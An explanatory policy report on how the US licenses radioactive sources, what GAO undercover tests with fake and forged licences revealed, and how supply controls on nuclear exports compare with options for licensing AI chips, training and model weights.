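# Licensing the supply of dangerous technology, from radioactive material to AI

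## What it means to license the supply of a technology

Licensing the supply of a technology means that nobody may obtain it without a government's permission. Governments do this for radioactive material, explosives and some drug ingredients, and in recent years policymakers have debated whether to do something similar for artificial intelligence. The US system for radioactive material is a useful example of how a licence works because it covers even ordinary objects, such as a tool used on building sites.

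Take a road-building company that wants a portable nuclear gauge, an instrument for checking how dense and how damp the ground is. The commonest type, according to the Federal Register (2005), holds two small radioactive sources in sealed capsules. One contains 8 to 10 millicuries of caesium-137 and measures density. The other contains 40 to 50 millicuries of americium-241 mixed with beryllium and measures moisture. (A millicurie is the amount of material in which 37 million atoms break down every second.)

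The company needs a licence before it can buy or possess a gauge, as the gauge maker Troxler (2012) tells its customers. The licence comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in most states, from a state agency that has taken over licensing by agreement with the NRC. *Transfer of byproduct material*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), also requires the seller to verify before shipping that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material in the gauge. "Byproduct material" is the legal name for most of the radioactive material that industry and hospitals use. A licence for caesium alone isn't enough, because the gauge also contains americium. The seller can read a copy of the licence or accept a written statement from the buyer giving the licence number, the issuing agency and the expiry date. A seller with doubts can ask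 the regulator.

### A prohibition with exceptions

Licensing rests on a default prohibition. Under the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability to Domestic Licensing of Byproduct Material*, no person may "manufacture, produce, transfer, receive, acquire, own, possess, or use" byproduct material unless a licence authorises it or an exemption applies. Covering all these activities matters because if the law prohibited only harmful use, someone could legally build up a stockpile and break no rule until they used it.

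A licence is an individually granted exception to a prohibition. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, define permits in general in nearly the same way, as an agency's permission "to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". They add that the agency must have discretion over the grant and that courts must be able to review it. A schedule to a UK statute, *Nuclear regulations* (2020), likewise provides for rules that prohibit an activity except "as permitted by virtue of a licence".

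*Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance*, by the legal scholar Colin Scott, describes a typical regime in which the government uses applications to choose who may enter, and the licence's conditions bind the holder afterwards. The government can also monitor the holder and impose penalties, including revoking the licence. Scott regards revocation as harsher than criminal prosecution, because a firm can usually keep trading after a conviction but not after losing its licence. The threat of revocation gives a regulator strong influence over anyone who wants to stay in business, but much less over a thief, who doesn't have a licence.

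Several other instruments resemble licensing, and people often confuse them in arguments about AI regulation. The least demanding is notification, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as a document by which a person tells the regulator that they intend to use a radiation source. The person is not asking for permission, so the regulator has no request to refuse.

Registration is harder to define, because people use the word in two senses. Scott uses it to mean that businesses put their names and contact details on a list, which suits a government that wants to know who is active in a field but not to control who enters. In the IAEA's scheme, registration is a form of permission, lighter than a licence and meant for lower risks, and the applicant still has to show that the activity will meet the safety and security requirements. Scott also notes that a government can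 attach so many conditions to a register that it works as a licence. A useful test for any of these schemes is whether an official can refuse a transfer before it happens.

A ban prohibits everyone from acquiring the item. Under liability, anyone may acquire it, but a court makes them pay if they hurt someone. This can be a sensible way to deal with ordinary accidents, since the prospect of paying gives people a reason to take care. It is much less effective when the damage could exceed what the responsible person owns, or when that person meant to cause it.

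An export licence governs only the transfer of a technology across a border. To send radioactive material to a buyer abroad, the gauge seller needs an export licence, which the NRC issues under a separate part of its rules. A country that licensed only exports would control what foreigners could obtain from it but leave domestic buyers unrestricted.

### Specific licences, general licences and exemptions

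A specific licence, one of two types that US law provides for radioactive material, goes to a named person who has applied for it. The NRC approves the application if the law allows the purpose, the equipment and facilities are adequate to protect health, and the applicant has the training and experience to use the material safely. These criteria are mostly about competence, and the NRC screens applicants for bad intent under separate guidance. The permission is narrow. Troxler's *Obtaining a License* warns gauge owners that they generally need an approved amendment before they move the work to a new location or acquire material that the licence doesn't list.

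A general licence is written into an NRC regulation and covers anyone who meets the conditions there, without an application or a named holder. The NRC's *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials* gives luminous exit signs, static eliminators and fixed gauges as examples. Manufacturers design these devices to be usable without radiation training, so the NRC evaluates the devices and the few companies that supply them instead of judging each user's competence.

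An exemption goes further and takes the user out of the licensing system. Anyone may own a smoke detector that contains up to one microcurie of americium-241. A portable gauge contains at least 40,000 times that amount. The regulator still controls the supply of detectors, because the company that makes or first sells them needs a specific licence. To stop people getting round its limits on small exempt quantities, the NRC also forbids combining them to produce a stronger radiation level if the total exceeds the limit.

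Biber and Ruhl place all of these on one spectrum, with exemption at one end and prohibition at the other. Under a general permit, people may go ahead until the agency stops them, and under a specific permit, they must wait until the agency approves. An agency can withdraw a general permit from someone who abuses it but can't regain control over a single exempt activity, though the two arrangements look similar to the user. Biber and Ruhl argue that where a technology belongs on the spectrum depends on how much harm the activity could do and how much the process burdens everyone involved. Individual review is worthwhile when a lot depends on the details of the case, and mostly wasteful when each activity carries a small risk and the applications all look alike.

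The portable gauge is a borderline case. Its buyers have needed specific licences, but Bolger, Hammond and colleagues observe in *Guidance for the Implementation of 10 CFR Part 31 Subpart C*, a draft by NRC staff, that most of those licences carry the same conditions and commitments and differ only in names and places. In May 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a new class of "standard general licences", under an executive order that set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for final rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026), lists five uses that the new class would cover: portable gauges, fixed gauges, analytical equipment, in-vitro testing and certain medical uses.

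Under the draft guidance, a gauge buyer would submit a registration form at least 30 days before acquiring a gauge, pay a fee and certify that they understood the requirements. The NRC would have to validate the form and assign a number before the buyer could receive the gauge. The buyer's total holdings would also have to stay below the level at which the NRC's stricter security rules begin. Lawyers would call this a general licence, since the permission comes from a regulation. An official would still check each buyer beforehand, but less thoroughly than before, by validating a form instead of assessing an application. When someone proposes to "license" or "register" AI models, the label is likewise a poor guide to how much checking the scheme involves.

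### Two other ways to reduce the same danger

All of these licences are supply-side controls, meaning rules that limit who may obtain a dangerous item. A government can also try to deter people who already have the item from misusing it, or accept that some misuse and accidents will happen and try to limit the damage. The NRC's system uses all three approaches.

The gauge seller's duty to verify the buyer's licence is a supply-side control, but the system also uses deterrence and damage limitation. The NRC points out in its *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* that anyone who obtains a licence under false pretences breaks the law and faces state or federal investigation. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which had tested the system for Congress.) To limit damage, the rules on byproduct material require an emergency plan from applicants who want to hold large amounts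 in forms that could escape, unless they can show that a release would expose people outside the site to no more than a small dose. The plan must explain how staff would detect an accident and reduce its consequences, and must commit them to calling the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and practising the response every two years.

Deterrence works only if the authorities can identify the culprit and the culprit fears punishment, which a person planning a suicide attack may not. Damage limitation works no matter who caused the harm or why, but it starts only once the harm has begun, when little can be done about some harms. Supply-side control acts earliest. If it works, people with bad intentions never get the material, so nobody needs to catch them or clean up after them.

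Licensing burdens harmless users as well as dangerous ones. Nearly all the companies that want a density gauge plan to use it to measure density, but they all have to do the paperwork. Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the cost of a permit is fixed, so it is hardest on small firms, and that firms which already hold a permit gain an advantage over newcomers. Scott shares the worry about competition and adds that officials with the power to refuse a licence may use that power arbitrarily. Licensing can still be justified, but a supply-side control has to stop, or at least slow, enough dangerous people to outweigh the burden on harmless ones, and one that determined people can easily get round is unlikely to do so.

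### What there is to license in AI

The radioactive capsule is the obvious part of a gauge for a regulator to control, but AI has no such obvious part. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how developers make a model.

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, used in a network of simple calculations. Developers start with random weights and run training data through the network while a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to them. For a language model, the data is an enormous quantity of text and computer code, and the adjustments make the network better at predicting what comes next in the text. The finished weights fit in a file, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

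Training compute is the total number of calculations that the training takes. Engineers often estimate it for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about six calculations per weight for each token, or 6 × 10²⁴ in total. An ordinary computer could not finish that in any useful time, so developers run thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres, for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, but far fewer for any one user.

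Developers then decide how to let other people use their models. A closed model stays on computers run by its developer or by a host the developer has approved. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the developer can refuse a request, watch for misuse or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and train further to change how the model behaves.

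A developer can also obtain some of a model's abilities indirectly through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. The developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains the second model to produce answers like them. The second model can learn more if the developer also sees the probabilities that the first assigned to each possible next word. Distillation doesn't require the first model's weights, so it is possible even with a closed model, as long as the developer can collect enough of its answers.

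A government that wanted to license AI would have to choose what to require a licence for. It could be chips, the training of large models, the release of weights, access to a finished model, or training data. Licensing radioactive material works, to the extent that it does, because of particular facts about the material and the people who make, sell and use it. What are those facts, and which of them also hold for AI?

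## How the NRC licenses radioactive material, and what undercover tests found

A radioactive source is a physical object that a supplier ships to an address, so regulators and suppliers have several chances to stop the wrong buyer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested whether they do so three times since 2007 by posing as a buyer. Each time, its investigators obtained a licence, a supplier's agreement to sell, or the material itself. However, they never ordered an individual source from the two most dangerous classes, which have much stricter rules.

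### One purchase, from application to disposal

Suppose an oil-services company in Indiana wants to start well logging, which means lowering instruments down a borehole to find out what the rock is like. One such instrument holds americium-241 mixed with beryllium, as a portable gauge does, but much more of it. Say this one holds 5 curies, about a hundred times the amount in a gauge. (A curie is 1,000 millicuries.)

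The company applies for a specific licence. It states which material it wants, in what form and amount, where it will keep the material and who will use it. It also pays a fee. In 2023, the NRC charged $4,800 to apply for a well-logging licence, plus an annual fee. States set their own fees.

A reviewer then checks whether the applicant is a real business with a real use for the material. If the regulator doesn't already know the company, it must send an official to visit before granting the licence. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes officials asking about the company's operations, premises, radiation safety and staff qualifications. Guidance from 2019 includes questions about whether the company could keep the material secure. A reviewer who suspects that an applicant is fake tells two offices at NRC headquarters, which can pass the case to the FBI.

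The company can place an order once it has a licence for this material in this amount. The supplier has to check the licence before shipping, just as a gauge seller does. A copy from the buyer is enough for a source of this size, so the supplier doesn't have to check with the agency that issued the licence.

Once the source arrives, the company keeps records of it, accepts inspections and reports any loss or theft. When it has finished logging wells, it has to transfer the source to somebody licensed to take it, such as the manufacturer, another logging company or a disposal site, and this time the company has to check the recipient's licence. Half of the americium will still be there in 432 years, so somebody will need a licence for it long after the company has closed.

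Only the visit and the supplier's check can stop an impostor before the material leaves the supplier. Inspections happen after that, and only at companies in the regulator's records, so someone with a forged licence has no reason to expect one.

### Who issues the licence

The Indiana company now applies to the state, though until the end of September 2026 it would have applied to the NRC. Federal law lets the NRC hand over much of its authority over radioactive materials to a state whose programme it finds adequate and compatible with its own. According to *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026), Indiana's agreement took effect on 30 September, making it the 41st of these "Agreement States". Indiana took over about 213 licences, and the NRC planned to keep about 20 others, along with oversight of federal agencies and certain materials. The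 NRC also still controls imports and exports in every state, periodically reviews each Agreement State's programme and can take its authority back.

The states do most of the licensing. In May 2026, before Indiana became an Agreement State, the NRC (2026) reported about 2,700 specific licences of its own and about 20,000 licensees of the 40 Agreement States, nearly nine in ten of the total.

This division makes a forged licence harder to spot. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that only nine of the 39 Agreement States at the time entered all their specific licences in the NRC's database, the Web-Based Licensing System. The other thirty left out licences for less dangerous sources. To check one of those licences, a supplier had to contact the agency of the state that issued it.

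An impostor can also apply to whichever regulator checks applicants least carefully, because suppliers anywhere in the country can accept a licence from any state.

### Five categories of source

The IAEA ranks radioactive sources from Category 1, the most dangerous, to Category 5. The ranking is based on the amount of each radioactive material that can permanently injure a person who handles it or stays close to it without shielding. The ratio of a source's activity to that amount determines its category.

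The draft rule attached to NRC Commissioner Crowell's *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet* lists this amount for 16 materials. For americium mixed with beryllium, it is 1.62 curies. The Indiana company's source has a ratio of 5 ÷ 1.62, or about 3, which puts it in Category 3.

| Category | Ratio to the injuring amount | Americium-beryllium, in curies | Effect of close contact | Controls beyond the basic safety rules |
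|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | 1,620 or more | Permanent injury likely within minutes; death possible within an hour | Part 37 security, national tracking, compulsory check with the regulator |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | 16.2 to 1,620 | Permanent injury possible within minutes to hours; death possible within hours to days | The same |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 1.62 to 16.2 | Permanent injury possible after several hours; death unlikely | No Part 37 security or national tracking; supplier may rely on a copy of the licence |
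| 4 and 5 | Below 1 | Below 1.62 | Permanent injury unlikely | None of these |

The NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*, which dates from March 2013, sets security rules for any company that holds a Category 1 or 2 amount of radioactive material. The company must fingerprint and check the background of anyone who will have unescorted access to the material. It must be able to detect an intruder and respond, and it must plan that response with the local police. Portable devices need extra barriers against theft.

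The National Source Tracking System, in operation since January 2009, follows each Category 1 and 2 source from manufacture to disposal. Anyone who makes, ships, receives, dismantles or disposes of one has until the end of the next working day to report it. The entry includes the serial number and the site address, so officials can see which licensee has the source, though they can't follow a lorry along the road. (Some proposals for tracking AI chips have a similar aim.)

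Suppliers use a separate License Verification System, which the NRC added in May 2013, to confirm online that a buyer's licence is genuine. For Category 1 and 2 sources, they must either use this system or ask the agency that issued the licence. The system also uses the tracking records, which helps catch a real licensee who is about to exceed the licence's limit. The NRC counts about 11,000 transfers of Category 1 and 2 sources a year.

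Danger rises gradually with activity, but these duties all begin at a ratio of 10. A 16-curie americium-beryllium source is almost as dangerous as a 16.4-curie one, yet a supplier can sell the smaller one after reading a copy of the buyer's licence and must check the licence with the regulator before selling the larger one. Any threshold treats some nearly identical sources differently. This becomes a weakness when a buyer can avoid the stricter check by placing two orders just below the threshold.

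The NRC is also reconsidering how much security to require for Category 1 and Category 2 quantities of radioactive material. Its *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) counts about 80,000 such quantities in the country and proposes to lighten several Part 37 duties. Companies would no longer have to repeat background checks every ten years, confirm every week that their Category 2 material was still there, or run a separate programme for testing alarms. They would give refresher training and meet the local police at least every three years instead of every year, unless something important changed.

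The NRC says that no repeat background check has ever led a company to withdraw someone's access. This is some evidence that the checks add little, but the requirement began in 2013 and each person is rechecked once every ten years, so the record covers little more than one round. The NRC also says of the weekly checks that workers handle many Category 2 sources every day and would notice one missing. This is persuasive for a radiography camera in constant use, but less so for a source in a storeroom.

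### Adding up small holdings

A threshold for single sources would be easy to get round if a company could keep ten smaller ones in a cupboard. Part 37 therefore has an aggregation rule. The company divides each holding by the Category 2 threshold for that material and adds up the results:

(holding 1 ÷ its threshold) + (holding 2 ÷ its threshold) + … ≥ 1

If the total is 1 or more, the company must meet the Category 2 requirements for all the sources. Because each term is a fraction of a threshold, the sum works for a mixture of materials as well as for several sources of the same kind.

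A firm might have two sources, one at 60% of the Category 2 threshold and the other at 50%. Each alone is in Category 3, but the percentages add up to 110%, so the firm has to meet the Part 37 security requirements. If both are americium-beryllium, they hold 9.7 and 8.1 curies, a total of 17.8 against a threshold of 16.2.

The rule counts sources together if a person could reach them by getting through a single physical barrier. If the firm locked the two in separate secure rooms, so that a thief would have to break into both, each would count on its own and neither would reach 1. This makes sense as protection against burglars, since it limits what they can take in one break-in.

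Relying on buyers to add up their own radioactive sources does very little to stop a dishonest one. An honest firm knows what it owns and can calculate the total, but someone who buys one Category 3 source from each of two suppliers, under two company names, has no reason to. Neither supplier knows about the other sale, and officials can't calculate the total either, because the tracking system doesn't record Category 3 sources. The NRC considered adding security requirements to stop people from accumulating a Category 2 total this way, but its commissioners accepted the staff's advice not to.

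### Three undercover tests

In 2007, GAO investigators set up a company with only a postal box and got an NRC licence within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. Senator Norm Coleman, who was about to question the NRC at a hearing, said that nobody at the agency had checked whether the company was legitimate and that an official had even helped fill in the form. The licence allowed up to five portable gauges, but the investigators used an altered copy to get two suppliers to agree to sell them as many as 45. They reported that with patience and money they could have obtained far more from other suppliers.

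Radiation experts told the newspaper that a single gauge poses little threat, which is consistent with how little material it contains. If the gauges were of the common type described earlier, one holds about 3% of the amount at which Category 3 begins, five hold about 15%, and forty-five hold between 1.2 and 1.6 times that amount. The alteration therefore took the fake company from well below Category 3 to just inside it, with about a seventh of the amount at which Category 2 begins.

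NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan said "We've fixed the problem" and explained that officials would now visit applicants or call them in for a meeting. GAO tested that remedy in its 2016 investigation. It created three fictitious companies, two in Agreement States and one in a state where the NRC issues licenses, and rented an empty space for each. The investigators did not try to make the spaces look like working businesses. Each company applied for one Category 3 source just below the Category 2 threshold.

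Two of the applications failed because the visiting official asked searching questions. GAO reports that in the third case the official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key aspects of the business, and the company got its licence. GAO then altered the licence and used both versions to order from two suppliers. Each order was for a Category 3 source, but the two sources together exceeded the Category 2 threshold. If both were near the top of Category 3, the total was close to twice that threshold.

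The NRC did better in this test than in 2007. Site visits stopped two of the three applications, which suggests that visits work when officials take them seriously. The NRC retrained its own officials and the states', and in 2019 it rewrote its guidance to require in-person visits to every unknown applicant. GAO accepted that change and closed the related recommendation.

For the third investigation, GAO forged licences instead of applying for them. According to the NRC, GAO set up five shell companies, with websites, in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey, beginning in 2020. It rented no premises because no official would be visiting. Two American suppliers accepted the forged licences, took payment and shipped Category 3 material. An investigator refused each parcel on delivery, so the material never left the control of the shipper or supplier.

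GAO concluded that a real buyer might have accumulated a Category 2 quantity by buying from more suppliers. The NRC said the sources were the kind used in well logging, so the fake companies placed much the same order as the company in Indiana.

A third order, meant to test customs checks on imported material, failed. GAO was ready to buy from a foreign supplier when the supplier asked the state agency about the licence. The agency saw that the licence was fraudulent and called the FBI, which traced it back to GAO. No American rule required the supplier to ask, and it lost the sale by doing so. GAO then dropped the customs test because the other foreign offers would have either bypassed the border checks or forced it to use a shipper it hadn't vetted.

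The three investigations can be set side by side:

| | 2007 | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | One company with a postal box | Three companies with empty rented spaces | Five shell companies with websites |
| How they got a licence | Applied; succeeded | Applied three times; succeeded once | Forged it |
| Result with suppliers | Agreements to sell up to 45 gauges | Agreements to sell a Category 2 total | Category 3 material from two suppliers; a third order failed |
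| Step that failed | Review of the applicant, then the supplier's check | One visit, then the supplier's check | The supplier's check |

The supplier's check failed in all three undercover tests. By 2022 the NRC had made it considerably harder to get a genuine licence, but a buyer could still use a forged one as long as suppliers could accept licences on paper.

The NRC defended itself by saying that GAO had left Category 1 and 2 sources alone "because they agree the controls put in place since 2007 are effective". GAO said only that it didn't attempt those orders because suppliers have to check them with the regulator or online. The stricter controls are plainly better designed against forgery and may well be sound, but GAO didn't test them.

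### The proposal to make suppliers check

The obvious remedy is to make suppliers of Category 3 sources check with the issuing agency that a licence is real. The foreign supplier did this, and it worked. In 2022 GAO urged the NRC to require these checks immediately. NRC officials told GAO that they had the power to do so but saw no sufficient basis for using it. Instead, they reminded licensees of the existing rules and relied on a regulation that staff were already drafting.

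The NRC had considered tightening its rules on Category 3 sources before. Its *No NSTS expansion at this time* records that it proposed adding them to the tracking system in 2008. In 2009 NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve a final rule, but the vote split two to two and the rule was not adopted. In December 2021 the commissioners decided against tracking these sources, but told staff to write a rule on verifying licences.

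A year later, Dorman (2022) sent them the resulting proposal, *Proposed Rule*. It would have required suppliers to check every buyer of Category 3 amounts through the License Verification System or with the agency that issued the licence. Applicants would have had to show that they meant to use the material, for instance by installing equipment, before getting a licence. New devices with Category 3 amounts could have gone only to holders of specific licences, because general licence holders have no individual licence for a supplier to verify.

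The commissioners tied again. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2024) shows that Chair Hanson and Commissioner Crowell approved the rule, while Commissioners Wright and Caputo approved it in part. Wright and Caputo supported minor updates to the list of ways to verify a licence but opposed the compulsory check. The NRC ended the project on 2 April 2024 with *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024).

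In March 2026, GAO still listed its two recommendations from 2022 as open, and the NRC had taken no further action on compulsory checks. The NRC had also postponed its work on security features for licences, such as QR codes, and expected to finish it in early 2027.

Caputo made the fullest case against the rule in *Comments of Commissioner Caputo on SECY-22-0112*. The rule would have affected more than 4,000 licensees at a net cost of $23.1 million, and the staff could not quantify any benefit. The NRC's incident database held one report involving a Category 3 source between January 2017 and February 2024. A 2017 staff assessment had found that the threat hadn't changed significantly since 1975, and a task force of federal agencies had endorsed starting enhanced security at Category 2. Caputo thought GAO's undercover tests had succeeded because of isolated failures to carry out sound rules.

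Wright (2024), in *Rulemaking Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, went further and found no evidence of "any threat, vulnerability, or consequence" that would justify the new measures. Crowell thought the rule dealt appropriately with vulnerabilities that GAO had exposed. Caputo cited a 2017 staff paper's conclusion that the data didn't support extra security and accountability controls for Category 3 sources held under specific licences. The draft that Crowell approved cited the same paper's recommendation to change the rules so that fictitious companies couldn't get licences or material.

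Wright's claim that there is no vulnerability is hard to accept after two suppliers shipped material to fake companies. Caputo's description doesn't fit the 2022 test very well either. The rules let a supplier rely on a copy of the buyer's licence, and both suppliers had one. If they read it and it appeared to cover the order, they followed the rules, and better training or enforcement wouldn't have changed the outcome.

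Caputo's objection about cost is more serious. If licensees paid the whole $23.1 million, they would each pay under $6,000 on average. That isn't ruinous, but the NRC would be imposing it on thousands of legitimate businesses to stop an offence it had never seen anyone except GAO commit. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the offence would be.

### Measuring harm in deaths or in money

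The main fear is a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. GAO and the NRC largely agree about the physical effects. A bomb with a Category 3 source would be unlikely to kill anyone quickly through radiation, and the same is probably true of much larger sources. The two agencies disagree about which effects should count when the NRC decides how much security to require.

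The NRC counts prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, and by that measure the case for guarding Category 3 sources more closely is weak. In 2019, GAO estimated that a dirty bomb with a Category 3 quantity could cause hundreds of deaths from the evacuation rather than the radiation, and billions of dollars in losses from decontamination, panic and the closing of contaminated areas. It recommended that the NRC count such social and economic effects too, but the NRC disagreed.

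GAO's best evidence is a May 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where about 1 curie of caesium-137 caused $156 million in cleanup and other costs. Category 3 begins at 2.7 curies for caesium-137, so this was a Category 4 amount, which is unlikely to cause permanent injury.

Whether a rule is worth its cost depends heavily on which harms are counted. Roughly calculated, a rule that costs $23.1 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $156 million incident by 15 percentage points over the period the cost covers. For a $2 billion incident, a reduction of about 1 point is enough. If only prompt radiation deaths count, and a Category 3 bomb would cause none, the rule is never worth its cost, however likely an attack is.

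Economic loss seems the better measure of this danger, since a dirty bomb would mostly cause disruption. An agency that ignores economic loss will conclude that a contaminated city centre is a minor event as long as nobody gets radiation sickness. The NRC's position has some merit, though. The IAEA's categories are based on injury to a person near the source, which is a poor guide to the cost of a cleanup. That cost also depends on whether the material is a powder that spreads or a piece of metal that somebody can pick up. The accident in Washington would also justify stricter rules for some sources below Category 3. If the NRC took economic loss into account, it might have to redraw the thresholds and cover many more hospitals and small firms, whereas GAO's immediate request is for a check on Category 3 buyers.

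The same choice bears on the NRC's proposal to replace full applications for portable gauges with a registration form. The lighter process seems sensible for a single gauge, which holds so little material that it would take around 300 to reach the Category 2 threshold. But the 2007 investigators arranged to buy these gauges in bulk, and about 30 to 35 of them are enough to reach Category 3.

### What the tests leave unknown

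A successful covert test shows that a route exists, but not how many people would find it or how often they would succeed. One of GAO's three applications succeeded in its 2016 investigation. Even if the three had been a random sample of fraudulent applications, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 1% to 91%. They weren't a random sample, because GAO chose the states, the story and the size of the source.

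GAO's investigators may also have been more or less capable than a real offender. They had time, money and no fear of prison. But they used only public information and ordinary technology, and in the second test they left their rented spaces empty, when a determined criminal could have furnished them and hired someone convincing to act as manager.

A low success rate isn't much comfort if a buyer can keep trying. With a one-in-three chance each time, three independent attempts give a 70% chance of at least one success:

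1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

A failed attempt can bring in the FBI, as it did in the last test, so a real offender might not get to try again. This is one reason checks are useful even if they catch only some impostors.

The NRC recorded 4,512 events involving nuclear materials from 2011 to 2020, but that total mixes lost and stolen material with leaks and accidental overexposures. NRC officials gave GAO a more useful count of 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990, or about one a year. In one case, in April 2019, a technician in Arizona stole three radiography devices containing iridium-192 from work. According to a court filing, the technician planned to release the material at a shopping centre, but police arrested the technician after a two-hour standoff. No check on buyers would have prevented this theft, because the employer was a legitimate licensee.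 Background checks and locked storage are meant to prevent theft by staff, and a country could do these well but be bad at the licence checks meant to stop false buyers, or the reverse.

Incident reports are a poor guide to false buyers because they depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong. A licensee notices a missing source, but a supplier who has been paid for one sold on a convincing forged licence has nothing to report. Caputo's figure of one report in seven years may therefore miss such sales. GAO's photographs of its deliveries date from November 2021 and March 2022, and the NRC says its staff learned of the operation when they were told about it in March 2022.

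Regulators could learn more without waiting for another undercover test by taking a sample of past Category 3 sales from suppliers' records and asking the issuing agencies whether each buyer's licence was genuine. If they checked several thousand licences and all were genuine, Caputo's case would be much stronger. Even a few forgeries would be hard for the commissioners to ignore.

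## Nuclear exports, drug ingredients and synthetic DNA: what supply controls achieved

GAO's undercover purchases showed that an impostor could get past particular checks on radioactive material, but not what happens when a control stays in place for years while people keep trying to get the item. Three other supply-side controls are more useful for that: exporting countries' rules on nuclear equipment, US restrictions on methamphetamine ingredients, and the checks companies run before selling synthetic DNA.

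A control can lead to denial, delay or displacement. Denial means the people a government wants to stop never get the capability. Delay means they get it later than they would have without the control. Displacement means they switch to another supplier, material or method, so the harm moves without shrinking much. The same control can have different effects on different people, and these effects can combine. If a smuggler loses a supplier and spends a year finding another, the switch is displacement and the lost year is delay.

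At first, these outcomes look alike. Orders fall, or the police find fewer drug laboratories, whether buyers have given up or are about to find another seller. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to measure what buyers end up obtaining, wait long enough for them to look elsewhere, and estimate what they would have obtained without the control. Economists have done most of this for methamphetamine. The evidence on nuclear weapons is much thinner, and there is almost none on synthetic DNA.

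### Nuclear exports

To make a weapon from uranium, a country has to enrich it, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Countries usually do this with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the main body that restricts sales of such equipment. Seven exporting countries formed it after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and it had 45 members by the time *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) assessed its work.

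The NSG's trigger list covers nuclear material and the equipment specially made to produce it, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Members may generally export these items to a country without nuclear weapons only if that country has put all its nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections. The NSG's dual-use list covers goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also help make a weapon or the equipment on the trigger list. Members agreed to it after Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light following the 1991 Gulf War.

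A buyer of dual-use goods has to give an end-use assurance, stating where the goods will go and what they are for, and promising not to put them to a forbidden use such as a nuclear explosive. The exporting government then judges whether the risk of diversion is acceptable. Blackford points out that governments have few ways of checking afterwards that the buyer kept the promise, so the assurance has much the same weakness as the paper licences used to fool suppliers of radioactive sources.

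Members tell one another when they refuse a sale, so that the buyer can't just try another country. But the arrangement is informal. Each member writes and enforces its own export law, and the group has no official means of punishing a member that does this badly.

No list can name everything that a weapons programme might need, so many countries also have catch-all rules. Under these, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted item if it knows, or its government has warned it, that the item may be for a nuclear weapons programme. The rules therefore work only when someone already suspects the buyer. The NSG added a catch-all provision to its guidelines in 2004. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* (Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) studied covert purchases of parts for drones used against Ukraine and concluded that governments also need to regulate some unlisted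 goods.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, using blueprints he had smuggled out of the Netherlands. He bought equipment for it through front companies, embassies and false end users. Henk Slebos, one of his key suppliers, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies, according to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The report *Nuclear Black Markets*, quoted in the same review, blames weak export controls and the "fatalism of Western suppliers". Many industrialists reasoned that if they refused to sell, somebody else would.

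Khan later became a seller himself. The Carnegie Endowment's *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005) names Iran, Libya and North Korea as countries his network helped, and cautions that much of what he did was still unknown.

By then the network no longer depended entirely on the traditional exporters. A factory in Malaysia, which was not in the NSG, made centrifuge parts for the network. The network also used firms in South Africa, which was a member but, in Blackford's judgement, did not implement the group's controls adequately. With the right designs, newly industrialised countries could make some of the most advanced nuclear equipment, and many of them had never agreed to restrict its export.

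Libya came close to getting a complete enrichment plant this way. In 2003, Western authorities intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way there, and the Libyan government gave up the programme later that year.

This looks like a plain case of displacement, from established suppliers to a black market. Blackford nevertheless counts it partly in the controls' favour. Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan if they could have bought the equipment openly, and the traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.)

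I'd add a further point in the controls' favour

A smuggling network is a less reliable supplier than an established firm, because the authorities can seize its shipments and arrest its members. Supply controls can therefore help even when they only push buyers from firms to smugglers. But the benefit is limited because, as Blackford notes, the arrests did not recover the centrifuge designs or the knowledge of how to use them.

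### Whether states need imports at all

Khan's customers wanted foreign equipment, but Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that almost any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls could catch. The machine dates from the 1960s and has not become any harder to build, while manufacturing tools have improved, information has spread and developing countries have become more capable. A secret centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect.

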